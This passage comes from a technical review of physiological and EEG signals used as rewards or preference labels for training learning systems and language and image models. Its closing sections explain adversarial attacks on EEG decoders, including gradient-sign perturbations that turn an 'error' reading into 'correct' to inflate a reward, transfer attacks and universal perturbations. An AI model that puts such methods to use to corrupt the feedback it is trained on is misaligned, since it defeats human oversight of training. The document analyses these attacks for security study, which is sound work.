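Physiological responses can also weaken as people get used to a situation. In *Using Virtual Reality to Study Spatial Mapping and Threat Learning*, participants approached flowers in the safe and dangerous zones of a virtual environment. Their skin conductance was about 0.02 higher, on the study's scale, in the dangerous zone, but it fell by about 0.04 between the first and last quarters of the task, as one would expect if people were habituating. A learner rewarded for low conductance would have gained more reward from the passing of time than from keeping people out of danger.

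Some people's skin conductance barely changes whatever they feel, which gives a learner a nearly constant reward. For everyone else, heat and movement distort the reading, and cleaning the signal may not help much. *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* (2026) found that cleaning improved the waveforms recorded during a virtual-reality balance task, but software did not classify them any more accurately.

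### A spider that adapts to sweat

In *Spiders Based on Anxiety*, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2024) used skin conductance as the only reward. Their intended application was exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared object in controlled doses until the fear subsides. A therapist would choose a level of anxiety, and the learning algorithm would find a virtual spider that produces it. Earlier adaptive systems for this therapy mostly relied on a therapist's choices or fixed rules, and Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues knew of none that learned from rewards.

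The spider had six adjustable features, including its size, its closeness and the way it moved, which made 486 possible spiders. The learning algorithm changed one feature every 20 seconds. Electrodes on the left palm measured the slowly changing part of skin conductance, and software converted this to a scale from 0 (the person's lowest reading in a relaxing scene) to 10 (an assumed maximum of 20 microsiemens). The target was 3 for the first 140 seconds and 7 for the next 140. The reward was highest at the target and fell on both sides of it. For example, with a target of 7, a reading of 4 gave a reward of 0.47 and a reading of 6 gave 0.93.

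Twenty-two people without a spider phobia tried both this learning system and one that followed fixed rules. All 22 had higher readings at a target of 7 than at a target of 3 with the learning system, compared with 16 with the fixed rules. At a target of 7, the learning system typically missed by about 2.6 points and the fixed rules by about 4.7, but there was no significant difference at a target of 3. People normally calm down over a session, so the rise in readings is good evidence that the changes to the spider affected them. The distress they reported also rose.

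It is weaker evidence that the system learned what frightened each person. A session allowed only about 14 changes, enough to try a small fraction of the 486 spiders. The rules may also have been unable to produce the most frightening spiders, which the learner was free to try. They set each feature according to the current level minus the target, divided by 10. With a target of 7, that figure can't fall below −0.7. But according to the published thresholds, the spider jumps or comes very close only when the figure is below −0.7, and reaches full size only below −0.8. An example in the paper does show the rules making the spider jump, so the actual software may have worked differently.

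Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues also sorted the spiders that had produced each person's highest reading. They fell into eight groups, none containing more than four people's spiders. This supports adapting to the individual, but each person saw only a few spiders, and a slow signal may sometimes have peaked after the spider had changed.

The fixed scale would underestimate anxiety in people whose skin conductance barely rises. If someone's conductance rose from 2 microsiemens at rest to 6 when terrified, the software would put their anxiety at 2.2 out of 10. With a target of 7, the learner would keep searching for a more frightening spider. The system stops automatically when a person reaches maximum anxiety, but if that check uses the same scale, the automatic stop would never trigger for this person. Any therapeutic version should let patients end the session through their own anxiety rating.

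### A wheelchair that follows the heart

Heart rate is easier to measure than skin conductance during exercise, and a target for it is easier to justify. In *PulseRide*, Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025) added motors to a manual wheelchair and trained a controller to keep the rider exercising at a moderate level. People who push their own wheelchairs often injure their shoulders, while those in powered chairs may get too little exercise.

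To set personal limits for heart rate and speed, each rider first pushed the chair for 45 seconds at each of three effort levels. For the next 20 minutes, the controller decided every two seconds whether to switch the motors on. It earned 1.2 points when both heart rate and speed were in the moderate zone. If either went beyond the permitted limits, it lost 1.2 points and the attempt ended. Besides the heart rate, the controller received a summary of the heart's electrical signal and two seconds of history, which may help it account for the delay between a push and its effect on the heart.

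Ten people without disabilities, aged 19 to 30, then tested the chair on two floors.

| Floor | Time in moderate heart-rate zone, *PulseRide* | Same, manual chair | Average drop in arm-muscle contractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate (used in training) | 86% | 72% | 42% |
| Carpet (new) | 73% | 43% | 25% |

Riders differed widely, which the averages don't show. Three spent only 34%, 45% and 53% of the time in the moderate zone. Zahid and colleagues suggest that these riders were pushing themselves harder, and the chair can't brake to slow them. This limits any reward of this kind, because it depends as much on the person's choices as on the machine's.

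The comparison chair had no motor, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of learning from the help that any motor would give. A fairer comparison would have used a chair that switched its motor on above a set heart rate. The goal is still sound. The rider is supposed to have a moderate heart rate, so the reward doesn't depend on guessing what the rider feels.

### Fear and delight can look the same

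The spider study does depend on such a guess. Of its 22 participants, 19 found the learner's spider more stressful than the rules-based one, and 17 found it more exciting, although the paper does not report the second difference as significant. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues acknowledge that amusement, like anxiety, can raise skin conductance.

Psychologists often place feelings on two scales, arousal (calm to excited) and valence (unpleasant to pleasant). *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links skin conductance and pupil size mainly to arousal, and heart rate and facial-muscle activity to valence. If heart rate reliably followed valence, a learner could use it to judge whether a burst of sweating came with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

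Pulse, heart rate and sweating may not show which emotion a person is feeling. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in healthy adults. It tested whether anger, fear, disgust, happiness and sadness each have their own pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs. More than half of the measures rose on average, but the pattern didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses to the same emotion also varied widely between studies, and the method used to induce the emotion explained little of that variation.

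Some individual experiments in their data illustrate the problem. In a 1990 experiment by Levenson, Ekman and Friesen, skin conductance rose about as much for happiness as for fear (standardised effects of 0.42 and 0.33), while heart rate rose twice as much for anger as for happiness (0.86 and 0.43). But in a 1992 experiment by Hess and colleagues, heart rate rose more for happiness (0.85) than for anger (0.63). A 1969 experiment by Averill is especially relevant to the driving reward because it measured finger pulse volume, which shrank by almost the same amount for happiness (−0.17) as for sadness (−0.18).

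The meta-analysis compares categories of emotion and doesn't directly test arousal or valence, so it doesn't show exactly how well bodily signals indicate pleasure. But a reward that stands for approval has to distinguish happiness from fear and anger, and the bodily patterns of those emotions overlapped.

The dispute is old and still open. A 2011 meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench claimed support for distinct emotions, and Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues challenged that interpretation in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (2013). *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* explains that, on the classical view, each emotion has a characteristic bodily pattern, and the variation comes from other sources, such as people controlling their reactions or weak stimuli in the laboratory.

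Another possibility is that the patterns last only a few seconds, so averaging over a whole film hides them. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022) recorded eight signals second by second from 45 healthy older adults as they watched five films of about 90 seconds each, chosen to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. Without using the film labels, software sorted the averaged recordings into five bodily states, and a different state was the most common during each film.

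In the group average, the matching state lasted for 67% to 100% of each film. In individuals it took up 24% to 45% of the film, compared with the 20% expected if all five states were equally common. A learner reading one person's body every second would have missed the expected state more than half the time, even during the amusing film, which had the best match. The time spent in the matching state was also unrelated to how strongly people said they felt the emotion, and a reward needs to capture that strength.

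Each emotion had only one film, so a state might reflect the film rather than the emotion. Pasquini and colleagues found the same states after controlling for brightness, contrast and sound, which rules out those features as the explanation but not differences in the story. Everyday use, such as during a car journey, would probably be harder because events aren't selected to produce distinct emotions. Studies that train software to recognise emotions typically choose material that separates the emotions as well as possible, according to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*.

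### Finding the missing sign

You can often tell from the situation whether a feeling is pleasant, even if you can't tell from the body. Arousal close to a wall is almost certainly unwelcome, so McDuff and Kapoor could treat a shrinking pulse as bad without identifying the emotion. This works as long as the range of situations is narrow. On a real road, a passenger's pulse might shrink because of a near miss, an upsetting phone call or a thrilling view. The designer would then have to write rules about which arousal counts, although bodily rewards were supposed to make handwritten rules unnecessary.

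A second signal could instead show whether a response is positive or negative. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues suggest adding EEG and gaze tracking to skin conductance. Facial expressions are another candidate. McDuff and Kapoor describe a 2018 study by Jaques and colleagues in which a program learned to sketch using people's smiles as feedback, and its sketches then elicited more positive expressions.

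The second signal would have to be accurate, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that skin conductance gives the strength of a reaction, $a$, and that a second decoder gets its sign right with probability $q$. The average reward for a pleasant event is then

$$qa - (1 - q)a = (2q - 1)a.$$

If the reward has the right sign 70% of the time, the average reward also has the right sign but is only 40% of its proper size. Individual mistakes are largest when the person reacts most strongly, so a terrifying swerve given the wrong sign could become the biggest reward of the journey. Random mistakes average out with enough data, but if the decoder consistently mistakes nervous laughter for delight, more driving reinforces the error.

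It may be simpler for a system to use physiological signals to detect when something mattered and how much, then ask the person to press a button once for "good" or "bad". Strong reactions should be fairly rare in ordinary use, so this would interrupt people much less often than asking them to rate every action. None of the three systems described here tried this, although the spider study already had the ratings needed to do so.

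## Can brain recordings supply preference labels for language and image models?

Developers train language and image models on preference pairs, which people usually label by hand. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether EEG could supply some of these labels. All three found that EEG contains information about people's judgements, but none clearly showed that it leads to better results than text, images or ordinary labels alone.

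### From EEG to a training label

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) replaces the annotator's choice with a comparison of two scores. A person reads two texts, one at a time, while wearing an EEG cap, and a decoder gives each text a score. The software labels the higher-scoring text "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Their decoder is itself a language model, Llama-3-8B, altered to output a single number instead of the next word. For each word $t$, it receives a list of numbers $h_t$ that represents the word and another list $e_t$ that describes the EEG while the reader's eyes rested on it. The whole sequence of these inputs is $X$, and the decoder's score for the text is $s_\phi(X)$, where $\phi$ stands for the decoder's adjustable parameters. Training requires $N$ pairs in which the better text is already known, and it minimises

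$$L(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-\left[s_\phi(X^{(i)}_{\text{chosen}}) - s_\phi(X^{(i)}_{\text{rejected}})\right]}\right),$$

where $i$ numbers the pairs. If the chosen text scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and a score 1 point lower adds 1.31. This is the same model of preference as in the method by Christiano and colleagues, because each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that their formula gives to the correct label.

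The new labels then train a second language model through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model on the pairs directly, by minimising

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{(i)}_{\text{chosen}} \mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{(i)}_{\text{chosen}} \mid x^{(i)})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{(i)}_{\text{rejected}} \mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{(i)}_{\text{rejected}} \mid x^{(i)})}\right]\right).$$

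Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a text that follows it. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before training, gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from the reference to satisfy a label, and a larger $\beta$ requires a smaller move.

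Suppose $\beta$ is 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen text and halves that of the rejected text, the expression in brackets becomes $\log 4$, $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

This formula doesn't account for the decoder's confidence, so scores of 2.01 and 2.00 produce the same label as scores of 5 and −5. A wrong label, whether from noise or an attacker, initially affects the model as strongly as a correct one.

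### Twelve readers and 400 film-review sentences

No suitable EEG dataset existed for this purpose, so Harada and Oseki used part of ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings made during reading. Twelve people had read 400 sentences from film reviews, already labelled as positive (140), neutral (137) or negative (123). Harada and Oseki counted every positive sentence as preferred to every neutral or negative one. "Preference" here therefore means positive sentiment, regardless of what each reader liked.

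They trained the decoder on nine tenths of the sentences and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every sentence. This gave 3,640 test pairs. The table shows how often each of two versions of the decoder picked the right sentence.

| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

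With the first decoder, adding EEG corrected about 130 of the 3,640 pairs, roughly a sixth of the text-only version's errors. The improvement was statistically significant for both decoders. The decoder got worse in the noise condition, which tested whether extra numbers of any kind would help.

Research on turning EEG into sentences shows why this check is needed. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that such models scored about the same on random numbers as on real EEG. The usual scoring method gave the model the correct previous word at every step, so the model could often guess the next word without using the EEG. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several leading systems still depend on that method. Harada and Oseki's decoder passed a test that those systems failed.

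Random noise is fairly easy to beat, though. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) points out that EEG recorded during reading can reflect what a reader sees and how their eyes move, as well as language processing. Harada and Oseki used the length of each gaze to match EEG to words, so the decoder may have learned something about how people read certain words and nothing about what they felt. Harder tests would swap in EEG from the same person reading a different sentence, or use only the eye-tracking data, which ZuCo also contains. Harada and Oseki report neither test.

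The text-only baseline is also weaker than it needed to be. The decoder trained on only about 360 sentences, even though ZuCo's creators had picked sentences with clear sentiment. Harada and Oseki evaluated their final results by using GPT-4o to pick the more positive of two reviews, and they could have done the same with the original pairs. GPT-4o would probably have got nearly all of them right, leaving EEG very little to add on this task.

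### The comparison with human labels

Harada and Oseki used DPO to train GPT-2-large, a small and very old language model, to write positive film reviews. They compared labels from the EEG decoder with labels from the text-only decoder and with human ratings. Only 47 sentences had human ratings. Pairing each of the 22 positive ones with each of 23 neutral or negative ones gives 506 pairs, but this is much less data than the number suggests because the pairs reuse the same 45 sentences. For a fair comparison, they restricted the other two kinds of label to the same 506 pairs.

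The model trained on EEG labels wrote more positively than the untrained model and did about as well as, or slightly better than, the models trained on the other labels. Harada and Oseki conclude that EEG can rival conventional human feedback, but the text-only labels did too, so the decoder's extra accuracy made no clear difference to the finished model. The comparison used too few sentences to establish that the three kinds of label are equally good.

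The study didn't save any labelling either. The plan is to train a decoder on a small labelled set and then apply it to a much larger unlabelled one, but the experiment trained the decoder on labels for nine tenths of the sentences and applied it to the remaining tenth.

The readers were trying to work out the sentiment of each sentence, which is most of an annotator's job, although the abstract says they "simply read text". In other parts of ZuCo, which *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021) used, people read only for comprehension. A decoder trained on readers looking for sentiment may not work on people reading for other reasons.

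Even with a perfect decoder of this type, someone would have to put on the cap and read both texts in every new pair, because the decoder takes EEG as part of its input. McDuff and Kapoor's network, by contrast, could predict a pulse from a new image alone. With long answers, reading takes up most of the annotator's time, so using EEG to replace the click at the end would save little effort.

### Adding EEG to an existing reward model

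*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is closer to real annotation. Researchers recorded the EEG of twenty-one people as they compared pairs of responses from models that answer questions about images. The recordings contained more information about human preference labels than about AI-generated ones. That difference is encouraging because it suggests that EEG reflects something about people that an AI annotator misses.

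The researchers then combined EEG with existing reward models. The combination consistently did better with real EEG than with noise, but no better than the reward models alone. Both results can be true because adding noise can lower accuracy. In Harada and Oseki's first decoder, noise lowered it by 3.9 points, so a signal that beat noise by 3 points would still have been worse than no signal. A developer needs to know whether EEG improves on the same model without it. This attempt was exploratory, and a better way of combining EEG with reward models might improve the results.

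EEG seems most likely to help where people disagree. A reward model that receives only the text of an answer gives every reader the same score, whereas EEG could in principle show that a particular reader finds the answer patronising. Harada and Oseki's design can't detect this advantage, because their labels don't vary between readers. A good test would check whether each annotator's EEG predicts that annotator's choice on pairs that split annotators about evenly.

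### Redoing an image until the viewer seems satisfied

Zhang and colleagues decoded individual judgements, but they used them to decide whether to redo an image, not to train a model. In each of their 1,300 trials, a participant read a prompt for five seconds, saw the resulting image for three, and then rated it "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" twice. The researchers dropped trials in which the two ratings disagreed and kept at most 50 trials with each rating per person.

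The best decoder, a network that other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of EEG, was right 80.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did well above chance for all ten people. However, dropping the inconsistent ratings removes the cases in which people were unsure, which a working system would have to handle.

The decoder used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, to avoid picking up the hand movement itself. This seems to have worked, since accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made the least difference. Eye movements are harder to rule out, because someone who has noticed the wrong number of coins in a picture may well look around it differently from someone who is happy with it. Removing the frontal electrodes, which are nearest the eyes, lowered accuracy the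 most, to 75.9%. The paper attributes their importance to judgement, but the preprocessing it describes has no step for removing eye-movement signals.

Timing the window by a button press also wouldn't work for a person with ALS who can't press a button, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the live system would time it instead.

They tested the full system on seven image generators, allowing up to five redos per image. Five people rated the results. The table gives the share of images the raters found satisfactory for four of the generators.

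| Image generator | First image | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% |
| Doubao-seedream-4.0 | 58% | 95% |

These gains are large, but the study had no control that redid images equally often without EEG. This control is especially important because EEG only determines whether another attempt takes place, not how the image changes. The model that rewrites the prompt receives the original prompt, the current prompt and the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows that EEG guides the process, but repeated rewriting alone could produce the same improvement.

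It is still quite possible that EEG helped. Suppose that rewriting achieved nothing and that every image from GPT-4o had a 65% chance of being satisfactory. If the decoder is right 80% of the time for both good and bad images, the share of accepted images that are satisfactory would be

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.8}{0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.2} \approx 0.88.$$

That is close to the 92% in the table, so a decoder this accurate could produce most of the gain just by rejecting bad images. Better prompts could also produce it, and the published results can't separate the two effects.

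One useful control would give each prompt the same number of redos as in the EEG run but ignore the EEG. Another would let software decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues already had a suitable score for this, a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that an image matches its description. If that score worked as well as EEG, most users would not need to wear an EEG cap.

The human ratings raise a smaller doubt. For Doubao-seedream-4.0, the share of satisfactory images rose by 37 percentage points, but the average rating on a five-point scale rose only from 4.13 to 4.23. If so many images had really gone from failure to success, the average would probably have risen more.

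### Eye movements as feedback

Eye tracking is the closest comparison to EEG in this field, and it needs much less equipment. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland et al., 2024) used eye-tracking feedback with DPO to control the sentiment of generated text, the same kind of task that Harada and Oseki later chose for EEG.

Much of the later work on gaze does not use live readers. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used software to predict how long people would look at each word of an answer, and gave a reward model those predictions along with the text. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on one set of human preferences and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another.

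These gains are larger than the gain from real EEG, but predicted gaze can't contain information about the person who made the choice, because software calculates it entirely from the text. It probably helps by directing the reward model to features of language that a small training set doesn't teach well. A signal that reflects ordinary reading can therefore raise accuracy without containing a preference, which is another reason for caution about Harada and Oseki's 3.6 points.

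Other studies report modest benefits from similar methods. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) found that predicted gaze sped up training while final performance stayed the same or improved slightly. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar et al., 2025) added both human and synthetic gaze to DPO and improved results on judging whether sentences are grammatical. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes spreading each gaze reading over neighbouring words, since earlier methods credit only the word the eyes land on.

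In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded online workers through their own webcams as they asked language models about topics of their choice. About ten times a second, software logged their gaze and mouse positions. In 695 comparisons, models that received only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time. Adding gaze and mouse data raised this to 64%. The 64% figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

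Mouse data was more useful than gaze data for training language models. Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident labels. An AI judge then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Labels from text alone improved the average score by 0.12. Labels that also used mouse data improved it by 0.35, but adding gaze as well reduced the improvement to 0.19, apparently because webcam gaze data is noisy. The extra accuracy that gaze gave the reward model therefore didn't carry over to the trained models. EEG labels could fail in the same way, so researchers need to test the trained model as well as the decoder.

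For images, a laboratory eye tracker gave somewhat better predictions. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, had 30 people make 1,800 choices between two generated images. Gaze predicted the choice with 68% accuracy, or about 75% when the software also used where the person looked last. The researchers tested the software on people whose data it hadn't trained on, a test on which EEG decoders tend to do poorly.

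### Immediate reactions and considered judgements

Even a perfect measurement of someone's reaction may be the wrong preference label. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people took 11 seconds on average to choose between two images. They divided their gaze about evenly between the two until roughly the last second, and the image they looked at first did not predict their choice. If a casual choice between pictures takes this long to form, EEG from the first second of viewing may miss it.

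Judging whether something is true can take much longer, and it often requires information that isn't on the screen. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease and receives two, one clear and friendly but with the wrong notice period, the other dull but correct. The tenant's brain can respond to the clarity straight away, but it can't respond to the error until the tenant checks the lease, perhaps months later.

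Chang and colleagues' data has this problem. They picked topics that users had probably heard of but didn't know well, and they note that the answers usually contained no errors that would be obvious to these users. Users tended to prefer the answers they read further into. How far they read is therefore a reasonable sign of interest, but a false story can be more interesting than an accurate one.

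Long-term benefit is even harder to capture. A student may be more pleased with a full solution than with a hint that would have taught them more. The difference in learning would show up in the next exam, long after the EEG recording ended.

Given the opening of a negative review, which asked whether anyone needs a 77-minute film to make its point, Harada and Oseki's trained model answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film. The labels rewarded this response because a positive reaction was the goal, but it would not help someone deciding whether to see the film.

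Ordinary preference labels have some of the same weaknesses, since annotators also click quickly and choose pleasant answers over correct ones. But a developer can slow them down by asking them to check a source, discuss a case or come back to it the next day. EEG could also record a considered judgement after that work, but by then pressing a button would take almost no extra effort. For people who can press a button, EEG therefore saves the largest share of effort on judgements that need the least thought. The case for EEG is much stronger for people who can't, and for them a slow, deliberate "yes" or "no" may be more valuable than a quick reaction.

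For some tasks, such as choosing a pleasing picture or a funny joke, the immediate reaction is what matters. For other tasks, physiological signals might help identify which choices need a second look. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy by counting how often people looked back and forth between the images. A developer could send the uncertain pairs to slower, more careful reviewers. But a tenant who fully believes the friendly summary wouldn't hesitate, so this check would miss the error in the notice period.

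## How can small added disturbances change what the decoder reads?

Someone who can alter an EEG signal on its way to the decoder can turn a reading of "error" into "correct" with a change too small to see on a plot. This is an evasion attack, which makes a trained decoder give a wrong reading by changing its input and leaves the decoder itself unaltered. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the data the decoder learns from. Researchers have carried out evasion attacks on many EEG decoders, including some that detect responses to bad feedback, but mostly on stored recordings.

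### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular output. In the arm and cup example, an attacker might want the decoder to label every window "correct", so that the arm earns a high reward whatever it does. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong output.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the decoder's design and every parameter. In a grey-box attack, they have only partial knowledge, typically the training data, and use it to train a substitute decoder. In a black-box attack, they can only feed signals into the decoder and record its outputs, which they use to train a substitute.

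Attacks designed on a substitute model often also work on the real decoder, a property that researchers call transferability. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task resemble each other. But resemblance alone doesn't explain why attacks can transfer more easily from one model to another than in the opposite direction, a finding that Zhang and Wu (2019) cite in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*.

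### The gradient-sign method

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method for images in 2014, and most of the EEG attacks build on the same idea. The altered signal is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the list of voltages in one window and $y$ is its label. The loss $L$ is large when the decoder's output disagrees with the label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss grows as each voltage rises, and the sign function keeps only the direction. The method therefore moves every voltage by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss.

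Suppose a decoder receives one voltage from each of two channels. It calculates $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and gives the probability of an ErrP as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The person has just seen an error, and the voltages are 0.4 and 0.5. Then $z$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.55, so the decoder correctly reports an error. With the loss $-\log p$, the gradient is about −1.35 for the first channel and 0.90 for the second. An attacker who can change each voltage by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ increases the loss by following the signs of the gradient, lowering the first voltage to 0.3 and raising the second to 0.6. Now $z$ is −0.3 and $p$ is 0.43, so the decoder reports "correct". If the reward is $1 - p$, it rises from 0.45 to 0.57.

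Random noise of the same size is much less effective because its effects largely cancel out. For example, raising both voltages by 0.1 changes $z$ by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the attack. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of voltages. A 1.3-second window from 56 channels, at 200 samples a second, contains 14,560 voltages. If a decoder simply added these up with weights of equal size, the attack would shift the total about $\sqrt{14{,}560} \approx 121$ times as far as typical random noise. Real decoders are more complicated, but the same effect helps explain why tiny, well-chosen changes can have large effects on their output.

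### Reversing an error decoder

Zhang and Wu were the first to apply this method to EEG. They placed a "jamming module" between the preprocessing and the decoder. A real attacker wouldn't know the true label of a new window, so the module uses the decoder's output as $y$ and alters the signal to move the decoder away from that output.

One of the three tasks was to detect feedback error-related negativity, the brain's response to bad feedback, which is closely related to the ErrPs that researchers use as rewards. The recordings came from 16 people, with 340 windows each. The disturbance could change each voltage by at most a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, so it had only about 1% of the signal's power.

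The table gives results for three neural networks, each trained and tested on the same person. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for good and bad feedback, so guessing scores 50%. The last column, calculated from the first, shows what the accuracy would be if the attack reversed every output.

| Decoder | Original signal | Random noise | White-box attack | Every output reversed |
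|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 75.1% | 74.4% | 25.2% | 24.9% |
| DeepCNN | 71.0% | 71.1% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| ShallowCNN | 65.9% | 65.8% | 34.5% | 34.1% |

For EEGNet and ShallowCNN, the attack reversed almost every reading. This is worse than destroying the signal, because a reward based on these readings would usually favour the mistakes. For people whose data wasn't used in training, the attack lowered the decoders' accuracy from about 63% to 37%.

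When the attacker knew less, the attack's success depended heavily on the choice of substitute. In the grey-box test, EEGNet's accuracy fell to 41% when the substitute was another EEGNet, but only to 67% when it was a ShallowCNN. In the black-box test, the decoder was trained on 14 people, and the attacker had recordings from two others and could query the decoder. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 76% to 33% with a substitute of the same design and to 70% with a ShallowCNN. Guessing the wrong design is only a modest obstacle here, because an attacker who can see the outputs can try several substitutes and keep the one that works.

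Averaging is a common way to reduce noise in EEG. On a different task, it greatly improved accuracy on clean recordings but gave no protection against attack. When Zhang and Wu attacked the average of ten responses instead of a single one, EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 97% to 3%.

### Moving a score by a chosen amount

Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each reading falls. A reward such as $1 - p$ can change considerably without any reading crossing the threshold, so it also matters how far an attacker can move the score.

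Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, tested this on decoders that output a continuous number. One estimated how drowsy people were in a driving experiment, using data from 15 of them, and the other predicted the reaction times of 17 people. For a decoder $g$, the attack looks for the smallest change to the signal that satisfies

$$g(x') \geq g(x) + 0.2.$$

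The designed disturbance succeeded almost every time, while random noise of similar size never did. For one neural network, it raised the average drowsiness estimate from 0.37 to 0.57, a larger shift than the network's typical error of 0.14. Simple linear decoders were just as vulnerable, and disturbances designed for them also worked on neural networks. Meng and colleagues warn of the opposite change, which would make a drowsy driver look alert. The same method can produce that change with the sign reversed.

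This experiment is the closest of the early ones to an attack on a reward. An attacker who can raise a score by a chosen amount can also choose when to raise it, for example only when the arm moves to the left. A threshold attack offers less control because it cannot improve the result for a window that the decoder already classifies as "correct".

### Attacks that are ready in advance

Wu and colleagues identify four practical limits of these early methods. The attacker has to calculate a new disturbance for every trial (recorded window), and a different one for each channel. The calculation uses the whole trial, so the signal has already gone to the decoder by the time the disturbance is ready. The attacker also needs to know exactly when the trial starts. Later work removed some or all of these limits, beginning with spelling devices.

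Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, attacked two kinds of speller, which let people type by looking at characters on a screen. One kind highlights the rows and columns of a six-by-six grid in turn. When it highlights the character the person is watching, the brain produces a P3, the surprise response from Zhuang and colleagues' driving study. The researchers calculated a fixed disturbance, or template, from earlier recordings. They added it just after the speller highlighted a different row and column, which made the decoder detect a P3 there. On recordings from two people, the speller selected the attacker's chosen character more than 90% of the time on average. The attack also worked on recordings from eight people with ALS.

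The other speller makes each of 40 characters flicker at its own frequency, between 8 and 15.8 hertz, and detects the matching rhythm in the EEG. The attack needed one template per character. It succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of eight people and was less effective for the other two. The researchers had chosen these eight from a group of 35 because the speller worked best for them, so the success rate for a typical user is unclear.

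Both attacks used templates built from recordings of the person or decoder under attack. Timing mattered much more for the first speller, where even a short delay weakened the attack. An attack on an ErrP decoder would probably also be sensitive to timing, since an ErrP is also a brief response to a particular event.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a person who keeps seeing wrong letters will probably stop using the speller. A person training a robot usually gets no such warning, because the decoded reward goes straight to the learner.

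#### One pattern for every trial

A universal perturbation is a single disturbance that works on almost any trial. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) found such disturbances by adjusting one until it lowered a network's confidence in the right answer across a whole training set. They allowed changes of up to 0.2 standard deviations, twice the limit in Zhang and Wu's feedback task. On the same kind of feedback recordings, balanced accuracy fell from 73% to 50% for EEGNet, from 65% to 52% for DeepCNN and from 68% to 53% for ShallowCNN.

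These decoders put nearly every trial in the rarer class rather than guessing at random, because choosing the rarer class produces the most mistakes. If a machine makes fewer errors than correct moves, the decoder would report an error almost every time. This kind of universal pattern therefore makes the reading nearly constant, whereas the trial-by-trial attack reversed it. Liu and colleagues also designed targeted patterns that push trials towards a chosen class.

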